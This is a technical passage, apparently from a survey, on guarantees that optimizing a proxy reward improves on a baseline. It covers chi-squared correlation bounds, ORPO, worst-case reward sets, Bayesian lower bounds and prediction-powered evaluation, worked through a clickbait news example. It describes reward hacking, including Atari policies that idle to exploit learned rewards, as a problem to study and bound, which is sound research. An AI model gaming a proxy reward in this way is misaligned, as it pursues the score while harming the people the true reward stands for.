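The right side eventually grows much faster than the left, so the guarantee ends at a proxy gain of about 1.34 standard deviations when r = 0.8 and about 0.74 when r = 0.5. The guaranteed true gain peaks earlier. At r = 0.8, the max-min bound is highest at a proxy gain of 0.77 standard deviations, where it guarantees a true gain of at least 0.34.

The true return doesn't necessarily fall at these points. If the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, the true gain is r × t standard deviations and keeps rising as optimization continues. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a similar result for selecting only options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. If the true reward and the proxy's error are jointly normal and the true reward varies more, the expected true reward grows in proportion to the threshold, even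 if the two are correlated. The guarantee ends earlier because r alone doesn't establish joint normality, and a true reward with the same correlation could instead drop sharply among the highest-scoring items.

The same condition applies to best-of-n sampling, for which χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1):

| Answers sampled | Proxy gain in standard deviations | Correlation needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
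| 2 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.99 |

Gao and colleagues selected from up to 60,000 answers, far too many for any realistic correlation to guarantee an improvement. A designer who wants a guarantee from a correlation can optimize the proxy only lightly.

### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which maximizes the proxy return minus λ√χ². The theorem's recommended value is λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²). Calculating the occupancy measures exactly is infeasible in large problems, so ORPO trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's visits from the baseline's, and estimates the ratio of the two frequencies from its output.

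They tried it on the traffic simulator and four other tasks:

- Pandemic: the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- Glucose: the policy doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients. The true reward is the patients' health, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- Chatbot: a small reward model is the proxy for a larger one.
- Tomatoes: a robot waters plants in a small grid world, and the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looks watered.

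The table gives median true returns over five runs. The regularized policies were trained to optimize the proxy with a penalty for distance from the baseline, measured by either action probabilities or occupancy measures. The table shows the best result for each kind of distance.

| Task | Baseline | Proxy, no penalty | Action probabilities | Occupancy measures | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
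| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty ended up far below the baseline, while every policy trained with an occupancy penalty beat it. The penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only about 21% in the pandemic task. Chi-squared usually did at least as well as KL divergence, except in the pandemic task. Some settings were unstable. For example, a KL penalty on the states visited in traffic had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6 across runs, so at least one run must have gone very badly.

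Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and reported the one with the highest true return. Liu and colleagues call this infeasible in practice, because a designer who could measure the true return wouldn't need the proxy. The smallest chi-squared penalty tried outside the chatbot task was 0.01 × σ_proxy, which matches the theorem's value only for a correlation of 0.99995. The results show that a good penalty existed in each task, but not that a designer with only the proxy could have found it, or that the theorem's bound was positive for the selected policies.

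### Why similar actions are not enough

The usual penalty in training chatbots compares action probabilities, which are much easier to calculate than occupancy measures. But this penalty can be small even when a policy is dangerous. In the glucose task, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step, but the differences accumulate until blood sugar is far outside the healthy range.

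Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty on action probabilities can fail, however the designer scales it. Their construction has four states, and the true and proxy rewards agree in two of them. In the third, the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is −1, and in the fourth the signs are reversed. The agent can move from the third state to the fourth but not back.

With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5, the baseline leaves the third state with a probability of 1% per step, and the new policy with 2%. The average KL divergence between their action probabilities is only about 0.0003. But the fourth state's share of discounted time rises from 12.5% to 16.7%, so the true return falls by 0.083 and the proxy return rises by the same amount. As γ approaches 1, the corresponding divergence shrinks to zero while the loss stays at about 0.083. The change does show up in the occupancy measures, whose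 χ² divergence is 0.028. This makes the theorem's deduction 0.144, which is more than the proxy gain, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the new policy.

The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, so the chatbot row has only one figure. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for language models trained over long conversations or with tools, because the model's earlier actions then affect which situations come later.

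### The 2026 comparison

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO on the same five tasks. They found that ORPO policies still visited some state-action pairs that the baseline never visited, and traced this to a discriminator that had received too few training updates. Training it longer reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case return. A mathematically correct guarantee can therefore fail in practice when the distance from the baseline is poorly estimated.

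The max-min policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO and were competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result partly follows from the method, which maximizes worst-case return. A more informative test used 1,000 random rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic tasks. Over a wide range of correlations, the max-min policies had the highest average return and the lowest variance, even though training assumed a single value of r.

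Liu and colleagues also tried a version for designers who know which features the true reward depends on, such as commute time and acceleration, but not their weights. Knowing the features excludes many implausible rewards. The resulting policies did best when the adversary was limited to the same features, and their advantage shrank when the true reward used features that the designers had left out.

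### KL divergence and the tails of the error

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the baseline's, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. The KL divergence is 2.3 for "always good" and 6.9 for "always bait", only three times as much. The chi-squared divergence is 9.1 for "always good" and 999 for "always bait", about 110 times as much.

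Whether the milder penalty is enough depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors are light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially with size, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the baseline, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy return with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the baseline.

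Suppose that under the baseline, the error exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³, so it exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy raises that probability to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the baseline. Errors above a million average 1.5 million, so the proxy return rises by 15, or about 17 standard deviations of the error under the baseline. The KL divergence is only 0.0003 because the new policy rarely departs from the baseline. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so the correlation bound gives no guarantee for this policy unless r is almost exactly 1.

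Readers of a news service with such a policy would notice almost no change. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps the true return near the baseline's. For a normally distributed true reward, the return can change by at most σ_true × √(2 × KL), so a KL divergence of 0.02 limits any loss to 0.2 standard deviations of the true reward. A KL penalty can therefore protect against large losses in some cases where it can't guarantee a gain. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic because the proxy return grows without limit while the true return doesn't improve.

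Kwa and colleagues prove that, if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true return grows without limit as the designer relaxes the KL penalty. Without independence, selecting for high proxy scores can fail to improve the true reward. In their example, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is zero for outputs whose true reward is above 1 or below −1, and normal with standard deviation 2 for the mediocre outputs in between. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet selecting outputs with ever higher proxy scores brings the average true reward back to zero, because only mediocre outputs have errors large enough to produce the highest scores.

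El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out how selective one can be when the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. Their rule of thumb is to select no more narrowly than about the top half when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, the top 14% when it is 0.99, and the top 1% when it is 0.99995. With narrower selection, the option with the higher score can be the worse one on average. If the goal is bounded and the error is independent of it, the damage is limited because the expected goal eventually returns to its level before any selection. They prove that the expected goal can fall without limit if the error has heavier tails where the goal is worse.

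Majka and El-Mhamdi add a case in which large errors are more likely when the goal is low. Stricter selection then drives the goal towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. So when error and goal depend on each other, a lighter tail isn't always safer.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on random text and on text from a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that output the highest-scoring result 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence above 13 but an average reward only about 0.02 higher. This is evidence against heavy tails, though a search of this size can miss extreme cases. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is dependence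 between the error and the true reward.

### Where the correlation comes from

The main objection to these guarantees is that nobody can calculate r without the true reward, which the log does not record. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values of r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method doesn't use the true reward, but the worst case is calculated from the assumed r, so the choice is no evidence about the actual correlation.

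However, designers don't need the exact value of r, because a lower limit is enough to guarantee some improvement. "Always good" has the guarantee for any r above about 0.17, while "always bait" would need r above 0.98. In the news service, a lower limit of 0.17 amounts to assuming that a bait item is worth more than about −4.8, though an editor might accept such a low limit without much thought. If bait were worth −5, r would be 0.16 and "always good" would lose its guarantee, even though it would help readers slightly more than before by removing something worse.

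Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a learned reward should satisfy their definition if it predicts well on data from the baseline. They prove that if its mean squared error on that data is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. But someone has to supply true labels to establish that the error is this small, which a later section discusses, and a modest number of labels can be very misleading. Suppose the service learns the exact true value of the items in 500 randomly chosen visits. There is a 61% chance that none of those items is bait. In that case, the measured correlation would be 1, the recommended penalty would be zero, and "always bait" would appear to qualify.

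Even a correct r may not give a useful bound. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both returns but no policy gets a positive bound. In their examples, much of the variation in the proxy comes from the situation rather than the agent's choices, as when readers click more in the evening. That variation lowers the correlation even though no policy can affect it. In one-step problems, a simple remedy is to subtract from each reward its average in that situation before calculating r. This shifts all policies' returns equally and, in the construction for r up to one half, raises the correlation to 1.

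No such remedy exists for actions that the baseline never takes. The correlation does not restrict their true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad, and any policy that uses them has infinite chi-squared divergence. If the news service invented a fourth kind of item that readers loved, neither bound could support showing it even once in a million visits. The service would first have to add the item to the baseline and then find a new value of r, because the old one applies only to the old baseline.

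## Guarantees that hold for every reward in a candidate set

A correlation can't support a kind of item that the baseline has never shown. A list of candidate rewards can, because each candidate gives a value to every item, whether or not the baseline shows it. Designers who are confident that their list contains the true reward can look for a policy that beats the baseline under every candidate:

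maximize over π: the minimum over R in the candidate set of [ J(π, R) − J(π₀, R) ]

Robust baseline regret has the same form, but with uncertain dynamics instead of uncertain rewards. Here too the baseline scores 0, so the best score is never negative. If the set contains the true reward, the policy's true gain is at least its score. This is consistent with the impossibility argument, which assumes that the true reward may be any function. The max-min bound of Liu and colleagues is the case where the set contains every reward with a given correlation.

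Because returns are linear in the reward, a policy that beats the baseline under each of several candidate rewards also beats it under all of their infinitely many weighted averages.

### What a third candidate costs

Suppose the editors of the news service can't decide whether clicks measure value correctly or whether bait is harmful, so they list both the proxy and the example's true reward as candidates. "Always good" gains 0.270 under the proxy and 0.183 under the true reward, so its guaranteed gain is 0.183. No policy can guarantee a larger gain, because none gains more than 0.183 under the true reward.

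Then another editor argues that good items merely have good headlines, and that readers enjoy bait as much as their clicks suggest.

| Candidate | Ordinary | Good | Bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks are right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Bait is harmful (the true reward) | 0.5 | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| Good items are overrated | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

No policy improves on the baseline under all three candidates. Averaging the candidates with weights 8/30, 5/30 and 17/30 gives every item a value of exactly 0.5, so all policies tie under that average. A policy's gains over the baseline under the three candidates, weighted the same way, must therefore add up to zero, so any gain under one candidate means a loss under another. The service keeps the baseline, and readers miss out on the 0.183.

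A less extreme third candidate also leads to a large loss. If it valued good items at 0.48 instead of 0.3, the rule would choose a policy with about 94% good items and 6% bait, and the guaranteed gain would be 0.014. The bait offsets the slight loss on good items under the third candidate, but under the true reward it eliminates more than nine tenths of the possible gain.

A designer may give each item its own range of possible values. In a one-step problem, the rule then moves visits from one item to another only if the new item's lowest possible value is above the old item's highest.

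### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Other rules also prepare for the worst reward in a set, but they don't protect the baseline. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, a 2018 paper, maximizes the worst-case return without subtracting anything. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, minimize the worst-case regret, where regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward. With the three candidates above, the rules choose as follows:

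| Rule | Policy | Gain if clicks are right | Gain if bait is harmful | Gain if good items are overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case improvement | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case return | Always ordinary | −0.030 | −0.017 | +0.019 |
| Worst-case regret | 90% ordinary, 10% bait | +0.020 | −0.267 | +0.069 |

"Always ordinary" has a better worst case than the baseline, with a return of 0.5 under every candidate, while the baseline could score as low as 0.481. But it leaves readers worse off under the true reward. The regret rule shows bait because two of the candidates reward it so highly that never showing it would mean a regret of at least 0.5. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to comparisons with the optimum for a related reason. A policy can fall short of the best one and still be beneficial, so such results can't separate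 benefit from harm. They propose the value attained with no agent deployed as the dividing line.

Comparisons with the optimum also need a limit on the size of rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example of a set without this limit, where every policy's worst-case shortfall is infinite and the rule therefore ranks all policies equally. The baseline would still score 0 under the improvement rule.

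When the set comes from people's choices, subtracting a baseline also cancels any reward offset common to all runs, which those choices can't reveal. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) start from comparisons between pairs of recorded runs and, as in HC-RLHF, assume that only differences in reward affect people's choices. Their method finds the reward function that fits the choices best and keeps every function that fits nearly as well. Because the offset is unknown, the worst-case return of a single policy means little. The method therefore maximizes the worst-case difference in return between the policy and a reference distribution of runs, which is the improvement rule if the baseline produced those runs. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the resulting policy performs nearly as well as any target policy whose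 behaviour the data cover. The maximization is computationally hard in general, so they suggest an approximate version for practical use.

Regan and Boutilier's criterion can choose a policy worse than the baseline, but their way of shrinking the set of candidate rewards is also useful for the improvement rule. They ask the user whether the reward for a state-action pair is at least the midpoint of its remaining range, so each answer halves that range. They choose the pair with the largest product of range width and visit frequency, using the current policy's frequency or the adversary's, whichever is higher. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the worst-case regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, although about two thirds of the original uncertainty remained. In a task that assigned computing resources to servers, with 900 state-action pairs, 200 questions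 brought the worst-case regret close to zero and covered only about 12% of the pairs. A simulated user with a known reward function gave the answers, so these figures don't allow for human error.

The news service would need to ask only whether a good item is worth at least as much as an ordinary one. A correct "yes" removes the third candidate and restores the guaranteed gain of 0.183.

### Doing at least as well as a demonstrator

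*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) applies the rule to an agent that learns from an expert's recorded behaviour, with the expert as the baseline. The paper assumes that the true reward is a weighted average of known features, such as a car's speed and whether it avoids collisions. The weights are unknown, but none is negative, so more of any feature is never worse. The candidate set consists of all such weighted averages.

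They treat the problem as a game between the agent, which picks a policy, and an adversary, which picks the weights. The value of the game is the largest worst-case improvement. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the adversary moves first. The agent then knows the reward and can choose the best policy for it, so the value is zero exactly when the expert is already optimal for some choice of weights. In the news example, the value was zero because the weights 8/30, 5/30 and 17/30 made every policy optimal.

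The algorithm finds an approximate solution by letting the two sides adapt to each other:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the resulting reward.
3. Shift weight away from the features on which that policy compares well with the expert and towards those on which it compares badly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then pick one of the policies found at random and follow it.

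The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average return of this random choice is at least the expert's return plus the value of the game, minus a margin. The number of recorded expert runs required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For example, with returns on the scale of a single reward, features between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 10,800 runs for 10 features and about 14,900 for 100, if the computations are exact and the runs are long enough. The main theorem assumes that the effects of actions are known, but Syed and Schapire sketch an extension that estimates them from the expert's runs.

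The method was tested in a simulator of a three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, hitting 1.1 cars a second. The algorithm's policy drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions a second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The algorithm's policy drove at medium speed, with no collisions and no time off the road. An older algorithm designed to match the expert reproduced both experts' faults.

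These improvements come from the designers' knowledge that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. If they are unsure whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative. But if they do this for every feature, the adversary can weight each pair equally, so that the features cancel and every policy earns the same reward. The value of the game is then zero, and the algorithm imitates the expert.

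### Stopping while every nearby reward still rises

Karwowski and colleagues define the candidate set by an angle. They treat a reward function as an arrow with one coordinate for each state-action pair, after removing any part that affects all policies equally. Two rewards rank all policies identically when the angle between their arrows is zero. The set contains every reward within an angle θ of the proxy. Their theorem implies that a new policy does at least as well as the baseline under all of these rewards exactly when

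proxy gain / ‖μ_π − μ_π₀‖ ≥ sin θ × ‖R_proxy‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Geometrically, the angle between the change in the occupancy measure and the proxy must be at most 90 degrees minus θ.

"Always good" passes this test for θ up to about 36 degrees. "Always bait" passes up to about 78 degrees, because it moves almost straight in the proxy's direction. A designer who assumed an angle of 60 degrees would get a guarantee for "always bait" but not for "always good". That guarantee would not cover the true reward, which lies about 140 degrees from the proxy. The proxy and the true reward had a correlation of 0.46 over the baseline's visits, but the angle counts all items equally, so bait's large error dominates even though the baseline rarely shows bait.

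Karwowski and colleagues use the theorem to decide when to stop training. They raise the proxy return step by step, apply the test to each step, and stop before the first one that fails. The return never falls under any reward in the set, so the final policy is at least as good as the starting one under all of them. Their procedure starts from a policy that acts at random, but starting it from the baseline gives a guarantee of improvement over the baseline. They also prove that if the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path, the stopping point has the highest worst-case return on that path.

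They tested this on 30,400 cases, drawn from small grids, trees and randomly generated problems. In 19.3% of cases, the true return rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy got stronger. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as the return under any reward in the set would fall, even if the true return would keep rising. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

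The researchers generated both rewards themselves, so they could supply the correct angle between them. A designer who assumes too large an angle only stops training too early, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the assumed angle is too small, the policy may in the worst case do as badly as one trained without early stopping.

### Probabilities instead of a fixed set

A single far-fetched candidate can block every improvement, so some researchers assign probabilities to the candidates. They update a prior distribution over rewards with demonstrations or comparisons to get a posterior distribution. A policy then has to do well under most of the posterior rather than all of it.

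There are two common ways to make "most" precise. One is a percentile, such as the gain that a policy exceeds with 95% posterior probability. The other is the average gain over the worst 5% of the posterior, known as conditional value at risk. Suppose the editors give "good items are overrated" a probability of 2%, "bait is harmful" a probability of either 1% or 0.1%, and "clicks are right" the rest:

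| Probability that bait is harmful | Policy | 5th percentile of gain | Average gain in worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Always good | 0.270 | 0.072 |
| 1% | Always bait | 0.470 | −0.128 |
| 0.1% | Always good | 0.270 | 0.088 |
| 0.1% | Always bait | 0.470 | 0.410 |

The percentile does not reflect bait's possible harm in either case, because the harmful candidate has a probability below 5%. The tail average includes the harm, but at 0.1% it is too improbable to change the result. Neither number is a guarantee about the true reward in the sense of the earlier theorems, because both depend on how much probability the editors gave that reward.

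Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the tail average partly because optimizing it is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, whereas finding the best policy for a percentile is NP-hard. Their method, BROIL, maximizes a mixture of a policy's average performance over the whole posterior and its average over the worst part, with weights the user sets. Performance can be either the policy's return or its gain over the demonstrator.

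*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) compares optimizing a policy's return with optimizing its gain over the demonstrator, on a small grid of white and red cells with unknown penalties. The only demonstration stayed on white cells, so the penalty for red ones was unclear. With all the weight on the worst 5% of cases, the policy optimized for gain avoided red cells completely. The policy optimized for return took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry large penalties. Those penalties matter less when measuring gain, because the demonstrator incurs them too. The paper explains that measuring against the demonstrator makes it riskier to enter states the demonstrator never visited.

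The BROIL results depended on how rational the researchers assumed the demonstrator to be. The return-based policy differed from the demonstration in one state because the model allowed for occasional mistakes. When the researchers assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator, the policy copied every demonstrated action. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety".

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) extended Bayesian bounds to Atari video games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They took 12 recorded games ranked by their actual scores, learned a set of 64 features from the images, and drew 200,000 reward functions from the posterior. Their lower bound on a policy is the 5th percentile of its return over these functions. To bound the gain over a baseline instead, one would subtract the baseline's return under each function before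 taking the percentile.

The lower bound revealed a bad policy in Beam Rider, a game about shooting enemy ships. The policy did nothing and survived until the emulator stopped it after almost 100,000 steps. Because the learned rewards gave a little for each step on average, its predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four normally trained policies. Its actual score was zero. Its lower bound was −1,557, while those of the four trained policies ranged from 7.9 to 31.5.

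A softer version of the worst case appears in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026). The adversary may replace the posterior with any other distribution but pays a penalty of β times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward of an item is then

−β × log( average of e^(−r/β) over the posterior )

Suppose again that bait has a 90% chance of being worth 1.0 and a 10% chance of being worth −2.0. The average is 0.7, but with β = 1 the effective reward is −0.07, well below an ordinary item's 0.5. With β = 10 it is 0.66, and bait looks better than ordinary items again. The formula also lowers the value of uncertain items that the baseline already shows, so a high effective return alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

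### When the set leaves out the truth

All these guarantees depend on the true reward being in the set, or on its having enough posterior probability. This condition can fail if the designer leaves out a feature. Syed and Schapire allow for this with a term for the largest error that remains when the known features approximate the true reward as well as possible. On the scale of a single reward, the margin grows by twice that error. If clicks are the news service's only feature, the error on bait is 3.0 and the margin is at least 6, which is larger than any possible loss, so the theorem is still correct but guarantees nothing. A designer who doesn't know that a feature is missing won't know how large the error term is either.

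A wrong model of how people choose can do more damage, because more data make the damage worse. Suppose the service asks readers whether they prefer a bait item or an ordinary one after showing them only the headlines. Their answers then reflect the items' appeal, which in this example equals the click rate. The analysts instead assume the answers reflect true value, and use the standard Bradley–Terry model, where the probability of a choice is a logistic function of the difference in value. The model predicts that 62% of readers choose bait if clicks measure value correctly, but only 8% if bait is harmful. If six of ten readers choose bait, the true reward becomes about 8,500 times less likely than the proxy under this model.

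Analysts who started with even odds between these two candidates would now give the true reward a probability of about 0.01%, and more answers would lower it further. Both Bayesian criteria would accept "always bait". Given enough answers, Zhan and colleagues' method would drop the true reward from its set, since it keeps only functions that fit nearly as well as the best one.

Fitting several reward models doesn't necessarily help either. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of several reward estimates for each answer and penalizes distance from a reference policy. Disagreement between the estimates is a useful warning when data are scarce, but if every estimate comes from the same headline judgements, they will all converge on the same error. Likewise, the two kinds of reward hacking in *Sail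 into the Headwind* (2024) come from statistical fluctuations in the preference data, so preventing them protects against estimation error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists determining when optimizing a proxy remains safe among the field's most important open problems.

In one of the Atari experiments, the posterior was overconfident even though the rankings were correct. In Breakout, the player hits a ball to knock out bricks, and a policy that never released the ball scored zero. Its lower bound was 1.0, higher than the 0.5 bound of a weak policy that averaged 1.9 points. A strong policy that averaged 401 points had a bound of −370, because the best recorded game had scored only 32 and the posterior was very uncertain about play at that level. The researchers then added two games to the ranking in their correct places, one from the strong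 policy and one from the policy that never released the ball. The strong policy's bound rose to 289, and the other policy's fell to −13.5.

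## Guarantees from measuring the true outcome

The two extra Breakout games helped because their places in the ranking reflected actual scores. The impossibility argument covers only logs of proxy rewards, so it doesn't apply to such data. When the data contain true outcomes, the held-out test of Thomas and colleagues certifies the true return without any change to the mathematics. To use it this way, the news service would only have to replace each click in its records with the item's value to the reader, but those values are hard to collect.

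### How many true outcomes a guarantee needs

Suppose the news service tries out "always good" and asks each visitor a week later what the item was worth. The answers lie between −2 and 1 and average 0.7. The service already knows that the baseline's true return is 0.517. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the answers are independent and lie within a known range, gives the number of answers needed to confirm a gain:

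n = range² × ln(1/δ) / (2 × gain²)

With a range of 3, a gain of 0.18 and δ = 0.05, n is about 420. If the service must also estimate the baseline's return, it needs about 830 answers for each policy.

A direct trial exposes readers to an untested policy, which learning from logs was supposed to avoid. The service could instead survey visitors who saw the baseline and use importance sampling. Each good item has a weight of 1/0.099, or about 10. The range of the weighted values grows tenfold, so the required number of visits grows a hundredfold, to about 42,000. Other items have a weight of zero, so the service needs true values only for the 4,200 or so visits with good items. In a problem this simple, it can also skip the weights and average the values of the good items. That takes only 420 answers, from about 4,200 visits. This shortcut stops working when a policy's choices depend on many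 situations or extend over many steps.

A t-test would need far fewer answers. If the standard deviation of readers' values is 0.5, about 24 answers are enough to confirm a gain of 0.18. But a sample that small can easily miss a rare harm. A policy that shows bait 7% of the time and good items otherwise is slightly worse than the baseline. There is a 17% chance that none of 24 readers sees bait, in which case the policy's results look just like those of "always good".

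The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of a rare harm when no cases have been observed. If a harm has probability p per visit, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent visits is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if no harm occurs in 420 visits, the 95% upper limit on its rate is still 0.7%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 visits without a case.

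The possibility of severe harm also raises the number of answers needed to confirm a gain in the average. If an item could do a reader harm scored at −100, for example through dangerous medical advice, the range of outcomes would be 101, and Hoeffding's inequality would require about 470,000 answers to confirm the same gain of 0.18.

### Combining a few true labels with many proxy scores

Since true labels are expensive and proxy scores are cheap, it makes sense to use both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple way to do this. Let f be a prediction of the true outcome Y, such as an estimate of an item's value from clicks and reading time. The service has predictions for N visits and both predictions and true values for another n visits. The estimate of the average true value is

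average of f over the N visits − average of (f − Y) over the n visits

The second term measures how far the predictions are off on average and removes that error. The 95% confidence interval extends on each side by

1.96 × √( variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N )

Suppose the service tries "always good" on 20,000 visits and surveys another 400 visitors. The predictions average 0.75, but among the surveyed visitors they are 0.05 too high on average, so the estimate is 0.70. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for true values, 0.25 for prediction errors and 0.43 for predictions, the interval is 0.70 ± 0.025. The 400 labels alone would give ± 0.049, and matching the combined interval with labels alone would take about 1,500 of them.

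The interval remains valid if the predictions are useless, but it gets wider. Predictions with the same spread but unrelated to the true values would give ± 0.065. Multiplying every prediction by a weight λ can avoid this loss. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is never higher than with the labels alone. The best λ can be negative. For example, under the policy that shows 10% bait and 90% good items, a higher click rate goes with a lower value, so if each item's click rate is the prediction, the best λ is about −13.

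The simple interval assumes the averages are roughly normally distributed, so a few hundred labels can miss a rare and serious error. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide versions without this assumption.

In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to policies with many steps. They fit a simulator to half of the logged data and use it to estimate the new policy's return. They then use the other half to correct this estimate, based on the difference between importance-weighted real returns and simulated returns from the same starting states. They swap the halves, repeat the process and average the two results. They prove that the confidence interval reaches the promised coverage as the data grow, and they test the method on inventory control, robotics, sepsis treatment and hospital records. In practice they sometimes cap very large weights, which adds a bias that the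 theorem does not account for. The correction also removes only the simulator's errors, not errors in the reward, so the result is a guarantee about patients' health only if the recorded reward measures their health.

People who evaluate language models have the same problem, because they often use another model as a cheap judge. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) corrects a judge's scores for search rankings with a small set of human labels, and tests the method on a public benchmark and a live product experiment. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected judge scores give more precise estimates than human labels alone only under some conditions.

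Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of true labels needed. In their experiments, the reduction was smaller. This limit matters most for the strongest models, because no better judge exists for them.

### Surrogates for outcomes that come late

Some true outcomes arrive too late to help with a decision. A newspaper might want to know whether its readers are better informed after a year, but it has to choose a policy now. Medical statisticians call an early measurement that replaces a late outcome a surrogate. In 1989, Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a valid one. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and once its value is known, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome:

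P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The surrogate then reflects the whole effect of the treatment. The heart drugs in the arrhythmia trial failed this criterion because they also affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not reflect.

Clicks don't meet this condition either. Suppose an item is worth nothing to a reader who doesn't click on it. A click is then worth 1.0 on an ordinary item, 0.875 on a good one and −2.0 on bait, so the value of a click depends on which kind of item the service showed.

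One surrogate rarely captures the whole effect on the late outcome, so in 2019 the economist Susan Athey and several co-authors proposed combining many early measurements into a surrogate index. The index is the late outcome predicted from all the early measurements, using older data in which the late outcome is known. Replacing the late outcome with the index is valid if the early measurements together meet Prentice's condition and their relationship to the late outcome is the same in the old and new data.

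If the news service built an index from clicks alone, it would find that a click under the baseline is worth 0.976 on average. Applied to other policies, the index gives these predictions:

| Policy | Predicted true return | Actual true return | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0 |
| Always good | 0.781 | 0.700 | −0.081 |
| Always bait | 0.976 | −2.000 | −2.976 |

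The index is exactly right for the policy that produced the data but badly wrong for "always bait". Adding other early measurements, such as whether readers leave within five seconds, would improve the index only if they distinguish bait from the rest.

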